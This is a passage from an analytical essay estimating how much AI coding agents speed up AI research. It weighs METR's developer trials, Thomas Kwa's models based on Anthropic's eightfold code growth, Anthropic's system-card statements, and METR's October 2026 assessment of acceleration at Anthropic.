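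Experience and task choice mostly affect the first number in this chain. A trial may understate how much AI speeds up coding for practised researchers if it tests beginners or misses the tasks people refuse to do without AI. Counting code may overstate the speedup, because it includes work that people do only because AI has made it easy.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses "serial uplift of 3" to mean that AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything three times as fast. Tripling the number of researchers would probably help less, since they would have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish.

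### Laboratory staff and trial participants

Staff at AI companies may gain more than the developers in METR's trials, partly because they use stronger, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that adding recent internal models to the data raised an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

Staff may also have much more practice. Anthropic reports that people who use its Claude Code agent spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, someone would reach 50 hours in two and a half weeks. Almost no one in METR's first trial had spent that long with Cursor.

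On the other hand, laboratory staff, like METR's maintainers, know their own code well, which leaves AI less time to save. They also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and a coding tool may not help much with that.

### Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in earlier years. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). In a July note, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Kwa used the eightfold rise to estimate researcher uplift.

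He assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI and that AI hasn't helped with anything else. Researcher uplift is then 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83.

This formula also assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. Kwa therefore tries a more general model in which they move time toward or away from code. It leads to the relation

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

where M is the growth in code output, g is the growth in code per hour of coding, and U is researcher uplift. As before, σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. With M fixed at 8, each value of σ implies a different story about what happened at Anthropic.

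| σ | Growth in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

In the first row, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers have moved most of their time away from coding. They could still produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would have freed many hours for other work. In the last row, extra code substitutes well for other work, so researchers spend nearly all their time coding and a smaller speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel when code output has grown by a factor of about e² (7.39), which explains the title of Kwa's note.

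The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.87x if researchers spent 30% of their time on code before AI, and 4.29x if they spent 70%. Kwa says he is very uncertain about this share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

A model with stronger bottlenecks also gives a lower estimate. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted to Copilot's autocomplete, eight times as much code raises output at the next stage by only 58%. But their formula holds human effort at that stage fixed, while Kwa assumes researchers can spend the hours they save on other work. Kwa considers very strong bottlenecks implausible because σ = 0.3 would imply that Anthropic's researchers code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding.

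### What the extra code is worth

An eightfold increase in lines of code may overstate the increase in useful code. Kwa reanalyzed METR's first trial and estimated that developers wrote 1.83 times as much code per task when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. He calls the 1.83 figure "sketchy". Becker and colleagues' own comparison, which adjusted for the forecast size of each task, found a smaller increase that could be due to chance.

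The table applies the simple formula to three assumptions about the code. The last assumption comes from Nate Rush, who commented on a draft of Kwa's note.

| Assumption | Growth in useful code | Researcher uplift | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line counts in full | 8x | 2.83x | 1.77x |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4x | 2.1x | 1.5x |
| AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value | About 2.5x | 1.6x | 1.3x |

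Kwa also considers that AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for this alone gives an uplift of 2.33x to 2.66x, and adjusting for wordy code as well gives 1.84x to 2.08x.

He doubts that wordiness could account for much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code when this rise began, so a switch from human to AI style can't explain most of it.

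Practice alone can't explain the rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old output either. The hypothetical worker who cuts the time per task by 10% with each doubling of practice would need about 11 doublings, or about 2,000 times as much practice, to improve that much. Better models, new ways of working and a shift toward code that takes less effort to write are more likely causes.

Barely useful code is harder to rule out. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as building a tool to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redoing all of a project's statistics to check one result. People may also spend more time coding with AI because they enjoy it. Kwa's model assumes that researchers divide their time to produce the most research, but METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt this.

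He replies that misjudgement in that trial was partly due to inexperience, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. But the trial found no clear sign that practice helped.

Kwa concludes that researcher uplift from coding agents is probably above 2x, and suggests 2.5x as a central estimate. Rush agrees that 2x is plausible for a single researcher, but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one metric. He also worries more about whose code the average covers. They disagree mainly about how much of the extra code has value. Anthropic could help resolve this by checking how useful a random sample of changes was for research.

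### Anthropic's statements about its own acceleration

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, for its Mythos Preview model. The system card described AI's effect on the company's overall progress as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and the acceleration as concentrated in engineering, not research judgement.

This statement is about AI progress, so the comparable figures from Kwa's model are 1.77x or 1.5x, both below a doubling. The lower figure fits "well short" better. With Greenblatt's exponent, progress would double only once researcher uplift reached about 3.5x.

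In a March survey, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own output, with a median of 4x. If 4x were the true uplift to researchers, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast, which would contradict the system card. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes the figure to mean that every employee could do four hours of work in one, and finds that very unlikely. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count all the time AI saves on their current tasks, including tasks they took on only because AI made them quick.

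Anthropic's public Risk Report stated that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. By August, Anthropic was less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains, Benzinga (2026) reported. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. "Not yet twice as fast" therefore described the uncertainty poorly, even if it was literally correct.

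Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the model's ability to accelerate research as "in line with current trends" but gave no speedup factor in its summary. If research was already accelerating, a model could be on trend and still speed it up further. Later that month, the system card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, according to Mowshowitz.

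In early November, Anthropic stated in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold requires that AI capabilities improve, or be about to improve, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and that AI be a plausible cause. Anthropic had concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross this threshold.

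### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staff. METR published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

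Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

This measures how fast models improve, so it doesn't depend on employees' impressions or lines of code. But it mostly covers tasks with clear answers, and AI could improve faster on those than on the parts of research that rely heavily on judgement.

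METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. The uncertainty in both figures is much larger than the difference between 1.8 and 2.

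Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions, and Anthropic said the information could help competitors. METR has nevertheless gone further than Anthropic did in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

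### Working back from progress to researcher uplift

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons backward from overall progress. Better algorithms let researchers get more capability from the same training compute. If those improvements alone account for a doubling of overall progress, they must speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because it isn't certain how much of the acceleration AI caused.

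She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms. This gives labour an exponent of 0.5, so its uplift must be the square of the increase, or 4x to 9x. Improvements also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. Anthropic's human workforce isn't growing faster than before, so AI has to supply more and more labour to maintain the faster pace. Cotra suggests the uplift needed today may be about 10x.

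Applying Greenblatt's exponent directly to overall progress gives only 3.5x for the same doubling. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about computing power and diminishing returns, which no productivity trial has measured.

Under Kwa's model, if code output were still eight times the old level and coding had been half the job, a 10x uplift would require researchers to get 12.5 times as much done in the rest of their work. Code output has probably grown since the spring, which would lower the 12.5 figure, but a 10x uplift would still mean that AI had become very useful outside coding. That would be a big change from April, when Anthropic thought the acceleration was mostly in engineering.

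Cotra notes that informal reports of about 12x from Anthropic's staff are close to her estimate. This is weak support, since self-reports have exaggerated AI's effect before.

### How forecasters have used METR's trials

People have mostly used METR's trials as a reason to distrust self-reports. In its May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) argued that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. A commenter in an online discussion started by wunan also cited the first trial's "downlift" when rejecting Anthropic's survey results for an earlier model.

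The discount is fair, but the trial doesn't show how large it should be. An engineer who supervises several agents in 2026 could make a larger or smaller error than METR's developers did.

Kwa also treats developers' refusal to work without AI in METR's repeat trial as a sign that AI now speeds them up a lot. The refusals are some evidence of that, though habit could also explain some of them.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a formula for labour and computing power that Kwa describes as similar to his own. Such a model requires an estimate of how much AI helps researchers today. If someone used the 19% slowdown and assumed that researchers spend half their time coding, the model would estimate AI progress at about 0.95 times its normal speed. A company that noticed the loss could avoid it by no longer using the tools.

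Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. With an exponent of 0.55, that implies a researcher uplift of roughly 1.3x to 1.6x, much closer to METR's trials than to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that Greenblatt's forecast was too low. Mowshowitz places the result several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and Cotra thinks it points to much shorter timelines than that scenario's authors have projected.

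### Hidden bottlenecks or early tools

The slowdown in METR's first trial may have revealed bottlenecks that also limit AI research. A forecaster who measured only how quickly the model wrote code would have predicted a large speedup and missed the time developers lost to prompting, waiting and checking. AI research has similar slow steps, such as waiting for experiments to run and working out why one failed. Benchmarks with clear answers may not measure these steps.

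The slowdown may also have been a temporary effect of early tools and inexperienced users. Models, users' experience with agents and work methods have all changed since then. The ten developers who returned in late 2025 were probably faster with AI than without it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this second reading more than the first. It measures the output of the whole research process, so it already includes time lost to checking and waiting. If bottlenecks had cancelled the gains from faster coding, AI couldn't have caused most of a doubling in progress. Lorica reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks, and one could still appear once AI has sped up the rest of the process.

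The 19% figure is therefore a bad estimate of researcher uplift in late 2026. The trial is still a good reason to ask how much of a coding speedup carries over to finished research, especially when a forecast is based on lines of code.

### Learning gains in a forecast

Extrapolating the improvement between METR's two trials requires assumptions about its timing and cause. In the second trial, the returning developers' ratio of time with AI to time without it was 31% lower than the first trial's average. If the two sets of tasks were eight months apart and better models caused the whole change, developers' output per hour with AI, relative to working without it, would grow by a factor of 1.75 a year.

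But suppose developers also went from 40 hours of practice to 160, and each doubling cut the time with AI by 10%. Practice would then account for a 19% fall, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Better models would account for the rest, a 15% fall, since 0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85.

| | All due to better models | Two doublings of practice removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the ratio over eight months due to models | 31% | 15% |
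| Growth in relative output per hour, per year | 1.75x | 1.27x |
| The same growth over two years | 3.1x | 1.6x |

In the table, a modest allowance for practice nearly halves the projected output after two years. Neither column is a forecast, because the trials are too imprecise. Even the 1.75x estimate has a 95% interval from about 1.1x to 2.8x.

Practice adds less to growth over time, even if each doubling of hours practiced helps by the same amount, because each doubling takes longer. At 20 hours a week, the two doublings from 40 hours to 160 take six weeks. The next two take 24 weeks, and the two after that take almost two years. A new model could restart some of this learning if it made old habits useless, but people would also lose some of what they had gained.

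### User skill when agents work alone

As agents work for longer without help, the user's skill affects how many of them one person can direct. Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes on each task, instructing the agent and checking its work. The researcher can handle 24 tasks in an eight-hour day, however long the agents spend on them. If practice cuts those 20 minutes to 10, the researcher can handle 48, provided there is enough computing power and work worth doing.

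Mistakes also waste more resources when one person directs many agents. Someone who misunderstands a problem may waste an afternoon when coding alone, but could waste days of computing time by giving 50 agents the same bad instructions. Choosing the right experiment and noticing a false result would then matter more than knowing how to phrase a prompt.

Companies may not have to wait for each employee to learn these skills. If one engineer finds a better way to check an agent's work, the company can put it in the instructions that all its agents receive. Output could then rise across the company at once, even among people who have hardly used the tool, so hours of personal practice would no longer predict uplift well.

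If agents eventually choose their own experiments and check the results, the learning curve of human users will have little effect on the pace of research. Progress would depend on the agents' judgement and computing power, which a trial that timed people at work would not measure.
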